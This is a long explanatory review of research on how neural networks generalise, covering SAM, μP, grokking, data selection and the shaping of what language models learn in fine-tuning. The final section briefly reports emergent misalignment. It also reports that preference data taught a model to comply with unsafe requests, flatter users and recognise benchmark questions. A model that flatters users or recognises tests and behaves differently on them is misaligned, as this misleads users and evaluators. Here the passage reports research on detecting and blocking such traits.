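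Measures that predict well on average can also fail consistently under particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, judging them by their worst results across experimental conditions. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one set of conditions. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, some measures were quite reliable in 90% of conditions, but none was reliable across both that dataset and CIFAR-10. A regulariser built on any of these measures might therefore work under the conditions its designers tested but fail under another training recipe.

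Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation in more recent networks. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They were trained on ImageNet with different settings, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Depending on the version of the sharpness measure, the correlation between sharpness and error was either close to zero or negative. Where it was negative, flatter networks tended to have higher error.

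The networks in the second group were versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the best networks on ordinary test images. On sketches and other shifted data, flatter networks consistently did worse. The learning rate probably explains this. High learning rates led to flatter minima, but they also caused larger changes to the original CLIP features that made the model work on unfamiliar kinds of image.

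The third group was 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. They differed only in their random seeds. On one test of unfamiliar sentence pairs, their error ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Neither hypothesis held when the researchers then trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks tended to have lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between the measure and test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, one version gave −0.68.

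These results don't refute the case for SAM, because SAM changes how one network is trained, while the correlations compare networks trained with different recipes. For example, data augmentation might improve accuracy but increase sharpness, and so hide a benefit of flatness among networks trained with the same recipe. The correlation among similar ResNets is consistent with this. But those groups included networks trained with SAM. If SAM lowers both sharpness and error, including them would produce such a correlation even if sharpness and error don't affect each other.

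Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple regression model to show why no single measure of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient β_i, which is the product of two weights. Depending on how the changes to the weights are scaled and combined, adaptive sharpness can equal the sum of the |β_i| or the largest |β_i|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, because it favours solutions with few large coefficients, while a small maximum is a better sign when many inputs matter about equally. The right definition of sharpness therefore depends on the true rule behind the data, which researchers usually don't know.

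Other methods predict generalisation from the whole course of training instead of the final minimum. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the final gap between training loss and loss on new data into the changes made by each update. If an update lowers the training loss by 0.10 and the loss on new data by 0.07, it adds 0.03 to the gap. The loss on new data is unknown during training, so the paper derives a bound on the total gap from the training gradients. A fall in training loss adds more to the bound when the gradients of individual examples differ more. The derivation assumes that the gradient on new data is never larger than a fixed multiple of the gradient on the training data, which may be false close to a minimum. In experiments, the bound followed the gap during training and responded correctly to changes in the learning rate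 and the amount of label noise. The bound captures more of the learning dynamics than sharpness does, but the experiments do not show that adding it to the training loss would improve generalisation.

### Why SAM helps

Two results from Foret and colleagues cast doubt on whether reducing sharpness produced SAM's gains. If it did, more exact versions of the method should work better. In an initial experiment, however, including the term that SAM normally leaves out made performance worse. They also varied m, the number of training examples that share one uphill move. Their bound concerns the sharpness of the loss over the whole training set, but networks generalised better when m was small, and sharpness measured on small groups of examples better predicted the generalisation gap.

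The two-weight example shows that flatness can increase without improving predictions. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) reduces the largest curvature by a factor of 50 and changes no prediction. In a large network, some of the fall in curvature could likewise come from rebalancing the layers, and the gain in accuracy could come from some other effect of SAM.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examined this question in networks small enough to analyse exactly. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples, using SAM with one example per minibatch, and measured sharpness by the trace. The table shows how small changes to the architecture affected the results.

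| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a strict condition on the training set | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Biases matter because they let a hidden unit respond to a single training example. The unit's weights point towards that example, and a negative bias keeps its output at zero for everything else. With one such unit per example, a network can memorise all 100 training inputs, giving the right answer on each and zero on all other inputs, without learning anything about the rule.

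To compare this network with one that has learned the rule, Wen, Li and Ma use the fact that, when a network fits the data perfectly,

trace = (2/n) Σ_i ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

where n is the number of training examples and ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For this task, the smallest possible trace with biases is 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorising network reaches this minimum. So does a network with four active units that computes the product correctly for every possible input. The two are equally flat, so sharpness gives no reason to prefer the one that generalises.

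When the network had bias terms, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its performance on new data declined further after 4,000 epochs. This is direct evidence that reducing sharpness can be harmful. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function gave a similar result.

With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, networks that memorise the training data can be as flat as networks that generalise. SAM still found a network that generalised almost perfectly, so something besides low sharpness must have led it to that solution. Wen, Li and Ma call the mechanism unknown, but their experiment with batch normalisation gives one clue. After training with SAM, the first layer relied mainly on the two inputs that determine the answer. The weights on each of those inputs had a combined size of about 42,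 compared with at most 5.65 for any other input. SAM may favour networks that use few features, although with batch normalisation the flattest solutions have that property anyway.

These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and Wen, Li and Ma acknowledge that they cover only a small subset of architectures. The results disprove the general claim that flatter networks generalise better, but they can't show how much of SAM's gain on ImageNet comes from reduced sharpness. Researchers could investigate this by training networks to the same adaptive sharpness in several ways, such as with SAM, a direct penalty on curvature and a different learning rate. If the networks still differed in accuracy, the training method would matter as well as the sharpness it produced. As a second control, researchers could replace SAM's uphill move with a random move of the same length, much as they use random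 masks to test the content of an explanation.

### Revisions and large models

Researchers are still revising SAM. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes an implementation that its subtitle calls "more faithful and effective", and mentions variants that reduce the computation or adapt the method to data in which some classes are rare. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) continues the debate about whether sharp minima generalise worse, and comes with code for measuring the volume of minima.

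SAM's extra computation is harder to justify for large language models than for image classifiers. Foret and colleagues trained most of their networks for hundreds of epochs, and SAM's advantage on ImageNet grew as ordinary training began to overfit. Developers usually train large language models on most of the text only once or a few times, so repetition causes less overfitting. They could also use the computation for SAM's second gradient to train on more text or to train a larger model. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the conditions in which SAM has worked, because the model is trained on the same examples repeatedly. The extra computation is also small compared with the original training.

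## Which other accounts of how networks learn have changed training?

Researchers have also used accounts of learning other than sharpness to change the size of a network's updates, the arithmetic of its loss, its attention to grammar and the examples it trains on. Some of these changes save time or tuning, and others improve accuracy on new data.

### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

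Developers can rarely afford to train a large model many times, so they often guess its learning rate and other settings from smaller models. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains why this often fails. In a simple network trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the number of units in each hidden layer (the width) rose from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

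The paper illustrates the cause with a network that has one input, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (V·U)x

U lists the n weights into the hidden units, and V lists the n weights out of them. Under the usual rules, the random starting weights have a variance of 1 in U and 1/n in V. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the output becomes

f(x) = (V·U + c U·U + c V·V + c² U·V)x

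where c depends on the training example and the loss. U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. A single step therefore changes the output by about 100c at a width of 100 and by about 10,000c at a width of 10,000.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network prevents this, but in a wide transformer the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, then hardly change. This is because the outputs change more per step as the network gets wider and the embeddings do not, so a learning rate low enough for the outputs is too low for the embeddings.

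Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, scales each layer separately so that the activations in every layer change at a rate that doesn't depend on width. The table shows how the settings vary with the width n. Under the usual rules, all the learning rates are the same at every width.

| Setting | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of starting weights | independent of n | 1/n | 1/n² (usually 1/n) |
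| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | proportional to n | independent of n | proportional to 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | independent of n | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

In the small example, these rules turn the terms c U·U and c V·V into (c/n) U·U and cn V·V, which are both about c at any width. For transformers, μP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the length of the two lists of numbers that produce each score. Dividing by √d suits unrelated lists, but training makes the two lists correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d.

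To use μP, a developer tunes a narrow model and copies its settings to a wide one. The researchers tested this on German-to-English translation with a model of 40 million weights. With the same amount of computation, they could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations. The median score was 35.00 for searches on the full model and 35.33 for those on the narrow one. At the 25th percentile, the scores were 33.62 and 35.27, so μP helped mainly when a search was unlucky. When the researchers copied settings from the narrow model without μP, training diverged, which is good evidence that the scaling rules made the transfer possible.

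The method also worked on larger language models. For BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights lowered test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights, using 7% of the computation of the main training run. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. It performed about as well as a published GPT-3 model twice its size.

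The GPT-3 comparison was not entirely fair, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention. The rerun also trained in 16-bit precision, while the μP model used 32-bit because it often diverged in 16-bit. These differences may account for some of the improvement in loss, but they don't affect the saving in tuning.

μP does not address overfitting. It finds settings that lower the training loss, which also lowers the test loss when overfitting is not the main problem. The best dropout rate and weight decay don't transfer in this way, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The paper warns that μP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. Transfer to deeper models is also less reliable than transfer to wider ones, and for transformers it works with only one of the two common placements of layer normalisation.

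The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width where the model itself is still improving, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. The experiments show that this happens, but the researchers say the theory does not explain why. They released a software package that applies the rules in PyTorch, a common programming framework.

### Grokking and a rounding error

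In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. The usual example is addition modulo a prime number such as 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this sum in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network represents the numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and combines them using trigonometric identities. They measured the loss after removing all the other frequencies, and again after removing only the key ones. Both measures showed steady progress before the sudden improvement on new data. They divided training into memorisation, formation of the general solution, and cleanup, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), grokking occurs during cleanup because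 the memorised solution interferes with the general one until then.

This account explains the delay but is hard to use during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They therefore need a network that has already generalised before they know what to measure. The wave representation is also specific to modular addition.

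Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, investigated why networks often never generalise on these tasks without weight decay. They traced the failure to a rounding error in the softmax function, which converts a classifier's scores z into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

In the common 32-bit number format, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives 1. If the correct class has a much higher score than the others, their terms disappear from the softmax sum in the same way. The program computes a probability of exactly 1 for the correct class, a loss of 0, and a gradient of 0 for that class's score. With scores of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but a standard program returns 0. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse".

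The scores grow so large because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. If the correct class scores 2 and the only other class scores 0, doubling both scores lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the scores, and the researchers found that updates to the output layer soon pointed almost entirely in the direction that enlarges its weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth, which would explain why grokking so often depends on it.

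Two observations support the diagnosis. Improvement on test data stopped when softmax collapse began, and both happened later when the softmax used 64-bit precision. Generalisation also stopped in much the same way when the researchers deliberately set the gradient of the correct class to zero.

Prieto and colleagues derived two remedies. StableMax replaces e^x with x + 1 for positive scores and with 1/(1 − x) for negative ones, so the terms differ less in size. The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

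g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

Without weight decay, a network trained on 40% of the possible sums modulo 113 stayed at chance accuracy on the rest with softmax but generalised with StableMax. A transformer trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps, without first overfitting. The weights grew during training with StableMax, so grokking does not require them to shrink, contrary to what some earlier explanations suggested.

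StableMax changes the loss for every example, including those that rounding doesn't affect, so its success could have another cause. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected only the arithmetic. The gradients for the class scores sum to zero in exact arithmetic, so their program calculates the gradient for the correct class as minus the sum of the others, instead of subtracting 1 from a rounded probability.

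They tested the correction without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. Test accuracy was the same with the standard and corrected programs until it reached 61%, around step 1,250. The standard program then hit the rounding limit, and a spike in the loss cut its accuracy to 23%, while the corrected program continued to 85%. The spike occurred because Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. While the program rounds the gradients to zero, this average shrinks towards zero. When a few gradients become nonzero again, Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a huge step.

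With weight decay and Adam's usual settings, test accuracy on addition modulo 31 was 100% with the corrected program, 97.3% with StableMax and 94.3% with standard softmax. The last two averages each had a spread of about five points between runs. At two other settings of Adam, StableMax did not clearly beat standard softmax. However, Prieto and colleagues had designed StableMax for training without weight decay.

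Barron and colleagues also derived a formula for how confident a network becomes. They define the margin as the correct class's score minus the combined score of the others. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the number it divides by. With weight decay, the margin should stop growing near ln(1/ε). For three values of ε, the formula predicts margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. 32-bit arithmetic fails when the margin exceeds 16.6, and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ leads to a margin just above that. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ keeps the margin below the limit and is enough on its own to prevent the spikes.

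There is much less evidence that the remedies help on larger tasks. Prieto and colleagues ran their main experiments on modular arithmetic, a task with binary digits, and a network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks, but rounding may not be what delays generalisation there.

In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax collapse happens only when the network gives the correct answer a probability above 99.99999%. The GPT-3 model trained with μP had a validation loss of 1.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next word or word fragment. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme margins in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

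The limit is much lower in bf16, a 16-bit format, where rounding removes the gradient at a probability of about 99.6%. Ordinary image classifiers can become this confident. The normally trained AlexNet described earlier had a training loss of 0.004 on CIFAR10, which corresponds to about the same probability. Calculating the loss in bf16 could therefore remove part of the training signal on ordinary photographs. Correcting the bf16 arithmetic raised test accuracy on addition modulo 31 from 93.3% to 100%, but it may not help with photographs, because a network may already have learned what it can from them by the time it is this confident.

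### Suppressing attention to syntax

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied how BERT learns grammar while it is trained to fill in masked words. Each of BERT's attention heads controls how much the processing of one word draws on every other word, and some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds".

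This pattern appeared suddenly after about 20,000 training steps, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The order of events suggests that the attention pattern helps the model learn grammar. But among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with a stronger pattern were not better at grammar. To find out whether the pattern mattered, the researchers had to change it during training.

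They added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words that a separate parsing program identifies as grammatically connected, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs. "Grammar" is accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

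| Attention to syntax | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training made the model worse at grammar, which is stronger evidence that the pattern matters than the comparison of finished models. Promoting it throughout raised the loss without clearly improving grammar. Brief suppression lowered the loss slightly at 100,000 steps, but the benefit had disappeared by 300,000. The early gain also looks larger because the researchers chose the 3,000-step setting for having the lowest test loss at 100,000. The researchers say in their abstract that brief suppression improves model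 quality, but the longer runs show only that it speeds up learning.

All the suppressed models started training with the penalty, and the researchers varied when they removed it. After about 6,000 steps under suppression, the models began to improve quickly in another way, apparently by relying more on distant words. Removing the penalty well before this point made attention to syntax emerge sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Removing it during the rapid improvement produced the worst models. Removing it later did less damage, but the sudden rise in attention to syntax no longer occurred.

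Chen and colleagues suggest that learning syntax too early crowds out other useful strategies. Alternatively, any early restriction on attention might speed up learning. Grammatically connected words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Penalising random pairs of words at similar distances would show whether syntax matters for the speed-up. Early penalties don't always help, since a penalty applied from the start of training lowered accuracy in the experiments on class-selective neurons described earlier.

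### Choosing data from learning histories

Researchers can also use a network's behaviour during training to choose the data, without changing the network itself. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted "forgetting events", in which a network misclassifies a training example that it had previously classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, 15,628 of the 50,000 training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. Each image's count was similar from run to run, with a correlation of 0.89. When the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, no image had more than two forgetting events, so chance cannot explain the images that networks forgot many times.

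The researchers removed the images with the fewest forgetting events and trained a new network from scratch. Removing 30% of the training set left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 points. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random, which serves the same purpose as a random-explanation control, so the learning history did contain useful information about which images the network needed. Using that information made the training set smaller but did not make the network more accurate.

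The method saves little computation if it requires an extra training run. Toneva and colleagues ranked the images with a ResNet18, which took two hours to train, and used the ranking for a larger network that took eight. If training time is proportional to the number of images, removing 30% of them saves 2.4 hours, or only 0.4 hours after subtracting the two spent on the ranking. A shorter ranking run would save more, and the ranking was already reasonably accurate after 25 of the 200 epochs, which would take about 15 minutes.

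In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues recorded the probability that a language model gave to each example's correct label after every epoch. They call the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their standard deviation "variability". An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30. The researchers call examples with high variability "ambiguous" and those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn".

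They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to. The shifted test was an older collection of similar puzzles. Accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Older puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
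| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave better results on both tests than training on a random third. Compared with training on the full set, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the older puzzles but lowered it by one point on WinoGrande. The comparison is stronger than most because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each subset and included several rival methods. Selecting examples by forgetting events, which had worked well for images, did slightly worse than random selection on the older puzzles.

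The advantage also appeared in a task where the model decides whether one sentence implies another. Training on the most ambiguous third of the SNLI dataset gave 92.2% accuracy on its own test set, compared with 92.0% for training on all the data. On an independently written test, accuracy was 63.5% with the ambiguous third and 61.8% with all the data. Each figure is the best of three runs rather than an average, so the small differences are less certain.

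Difficult examples are not always useful. On WinoGrande, training failed when the researchers used only the most ambiguous examples and kept less than a quarter of the data. Replacing some of these examples with easy ones made training work and improved accuracy on WinoGrande, but lowered it on the older puzzles. Many of the hard-to-learn examples also had wrong labels. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, those images were among the most forgotten. Choosing the most difficult examples from a badly labelled dataset could therefore increase the proportion of wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues also have to train a model on all the data before selecting a subset, so their method takes more computation in total unless they reuse the subset.

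In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs* (AISTATS 2026), Tai, Zhang and colleagues estimate how training on one example changes the loss on each of the others. They connect the examples in a graph and average the influences to get a single number for the network. They prove that this number bounds generalisation under certain assumptions, and find that it correlates strongly with test accuracy when some labels are wrong. They propose using it to judge a model before test results are available. Their results support that use, but don't show that choosing data with the graph would improve accuracy.

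*D$^3$* (2026) applies a similar idea to scheduling the training data of language models. It measures how a small step of size γ on batch i would change the loss on batch j. If g_i and g_j are the gradients of the two batches and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of batch j's loss, the change is approximately

−γ g_i·g_j + ½γ² g_i·H_j g_i

Swapping the two batches leaves the first term unchanged but usually changes the second, so training on batch i may help batch j more than the reverse. This is a reason to care about the order of the batches, but the influences change as the weights do, so a schedule based on earlier measurements can become outdated.

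### What the successful interventions share

μP and the corrected softmax each fix a specific fault in the training procedure, and a calculation determines what the correction should be. Neither involves a penalty whose strength researchers must choose. They can check the correction directly, by testing whether activations change at the same rate at every width or whether the gradients sum to zero. With an explanation penalty, a network may be able to lower the measured quantity without changing what it relies on. Data selection avoids this problem too, because a network cannot learn from an example that is no longer in its training set.

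The successful cases also have controls that isolate the part of each method that came from the diagnosis. Copying settings without μP made training diverge, correcting only the rounding error prevented the loss spikes, and removing random images lowered accuracy more than removing images that networks rarely forgot. The syntax experiment shows that attention to grammar matters, but it doesn't isolate the reason for the brief speed-up.

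μP also meets the first test that Biderman and colleagues propose for a theory of training, because it predicts which settings will suit a large model before anyone has trained it. Predicting good settings is easier than predicting which features will generalise, since the researchers can derive the scale of an update without knowing anything about the task.

μP and the corrected softmax improve generalisation when poor settings or numerical errors prevent a network from learning properly. Selecting ambiguous examples changes what the network learns. It produced the clearest gains on test data that differed from the training data, but it had little effect on accuracy on ordinary held-out data or slightly lowered it. The methods whose gains are most strongly linked to a diagnosed problem therefore provide little evidence that suppressing harmful patterns makes an already well-trained network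 more accurate on data from the same source.

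## Can interpretability choose what a language model learns from fine-tuning?

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to shape how it answers. Generalisation here includes which behaviours carry over from the examples as well as accuracy on new data, because developers care about both. If the example answers are helpful and full of bold type, the model may learn to be helpful, to use bold type, or both. In an extreme case called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

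Several groups have used interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to try to control which behaviours a model learns from fine-tuning. In the most detailed attempt, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues inspect a dataset before training, predict what a model will learn from it, and then try to block or strengthen particular lessons.

### How a reward changes a model

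Fine-tuning often has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Bhalla and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

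In theory, preference training maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) the same probability after training, and r(x,y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β KL(π, π₀)

KL is the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that X-SHIELD also uses, and β sets how strongly training holds the model back. For a single prompt, this quantity can be rewritten as

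β log Z − β KL(π, π*), where π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best possible model is π*. Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain emoji, emoji add 1 to the reward, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the probability of each answer with emoji by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. After rescaling, 65% of answers contain emoji.

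Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. Subtracting one concept's score then removes that concept's effect without changing the others'. If correct answers also earn a reward of 1, and half of the answers are correct at the start, training raises that share to 88%. When the emoji score is subtracted, the share of correct answers still rises to 88%, but the share with emoji stays at 20%.

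This works only if the concepts are independent. If 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones contain emoji, rewarding correctness alone raises the share of answers with emoji from 20% to 28%. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence and attribute their main failures to cases where that assumption is false.

### Predicting what the data will teach

They applied their method to Dolci, an open preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. To describe the answers, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had about 65,000 features. Many of these were narrow versions of the same idea, so the researchers put features that tended to be active together into 814 groups. They then looked for concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers:

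1. For each pair, they measured how often each group's features were active in the two answers combined.
2. They sorted the pairs into 512 clusters with similar totals, which brings together pairs on similar topics.
3. They scored each feature +1 if it was active on more than 1% of the chosen answer but not of the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over each group of features.
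4. They compared the average inside a cluster with the average over all the other pairs.

Suppose four of a group's ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen answer, and one passes only in the rejected answer. The pair's score is then (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If scores average 0.3 in one cluster and 0.1 elsewhere, the difference of 0.2 predicts that training will strengthen the concept on that cluster's topic.

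Combining the two answers in the clustering step avoids a circular result, because clustering pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would guarantee finding such differences inside the clusters. The comparison with other pairs corrects for patterns across the whole dataset. For instance, chosen answers may be longer on every topic and so activate more features. The researchers also kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

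Another version of the method starts from the prompts and examines how the chosen answers differ for each kind of prompt. Unlike a count of refusals over the whole dataset, this can distinguish data that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that teach it to refuse harmless requests for advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, before and after training it with DPO. The predictions based on topics matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. Those based on prompts reached 0.58, probably because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method forecasts what training will do, which is the kind of ability Biderman and colleagues want from a theory of training. But the test prompts came from Dolci, so the result does not show how well the method predicts behaviour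 on unfamiliar prompts. Comparing the method with a predictor based on simple word counts would show how much of its accuracy depends on the model's internals.

The method also found that Dolci encourages some undesirable behaviour. Some of its preferred answers comply with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. Other pairs favour writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, adding web links to answers on sensitive topics, and giving flattering answers to speculative questions about physics.

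### Removing a concept from the learning signal

Once researchers have found an unwanted concept, they can intervene at four points in training:

- **Data filtering** removes the words or examples that teach the concept, or gives them less weight.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.
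- **Activation steering** adds a list of numbers that represents the concept, called a steering vector, to the model's activations during training.
- **Reward shaping** replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept.

It may seem odd to prompt or steer a model towards a behaviour that it is not supposed to learn. The DPO version of the loss shows why this can work:

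loss = −log σ(βΔ + λA), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The strength of the training signal for a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA), where Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and A is how much the steering or prompt raises it. At the start of training, Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 without steering. If steering favours the chosen answer enough to make λA equal to 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and the weights change less in response to that pair because the steering already accounts for the preference.

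*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), introduced this use of steering. A persona vector represents a character trait, such as flattery or malice. To find one, researchers subtract the model's average activations on neutral answers from its average activations on answers that show the trait. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching vector. Researchers can therefore use the vectors to monitor training or, before it begins, to flag examples that would teach the trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which limits how much of the trait the model acquires.

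Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes a concept from the activations instead of adding it. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, deleting that direction gives

h − (v·h)v

For an activation h = (3, 4) and a concept direction v = (1, 0), deletion gives (0, 4), whereas steering with a strength of 5 gives (8, 4). Steering makes the unwanted behaviour easy to produce, so the model can fit the training examples without strengthening it much. If the concept is deleted instead, the model has to fit the examples without using it. Deletion can fail if the model also represents the concept in another direction.

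### Traits planted in the data

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four interventions on habits they had planted. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one of five habits: mentioning goblins, excessive cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, bureaucratic formality, or overconfidence. For each habit, they rewrote 87,000 of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning (about 5%). They also replaced 13,680 of the preference pairs (about 5%) with new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed the habit.

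They changed both stages because preference training can hardly teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows. In the formula for π*, multiplying a probability of one in a million by 7.4 still leaves it close to zero.

Changing 5% of the data was enough to teach every habit. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to OLMES, a collection of tests of reasoning and knowledge. All four interventions reduced the planted habits. Removing individual words was less reliable for most of the habits, because a tone such as formality is spread over a whole answer and is harder to remove than the word "goblin".

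The experiment is good evidence that the interventions can block a known habit, but it was easier than most real cases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted answers and the examples the researchers used to calculate their steering vectors, so the vectors probably matched the planted habit closely. The researchers also acknowledge that deleting the planted examples would have solved the problem completely.

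Detecting a habit was also easier than controlling it. The vector for avoiding conflict detected that habit with an F1 score of 0.97. But when the researchers used it to steer the model, the best result was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the strength of the habit with the quality of the answer. The vector for overconfidence had the same F1 score and reached 1.58 when used for steering.

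### Unwanted lessons in a real dataset

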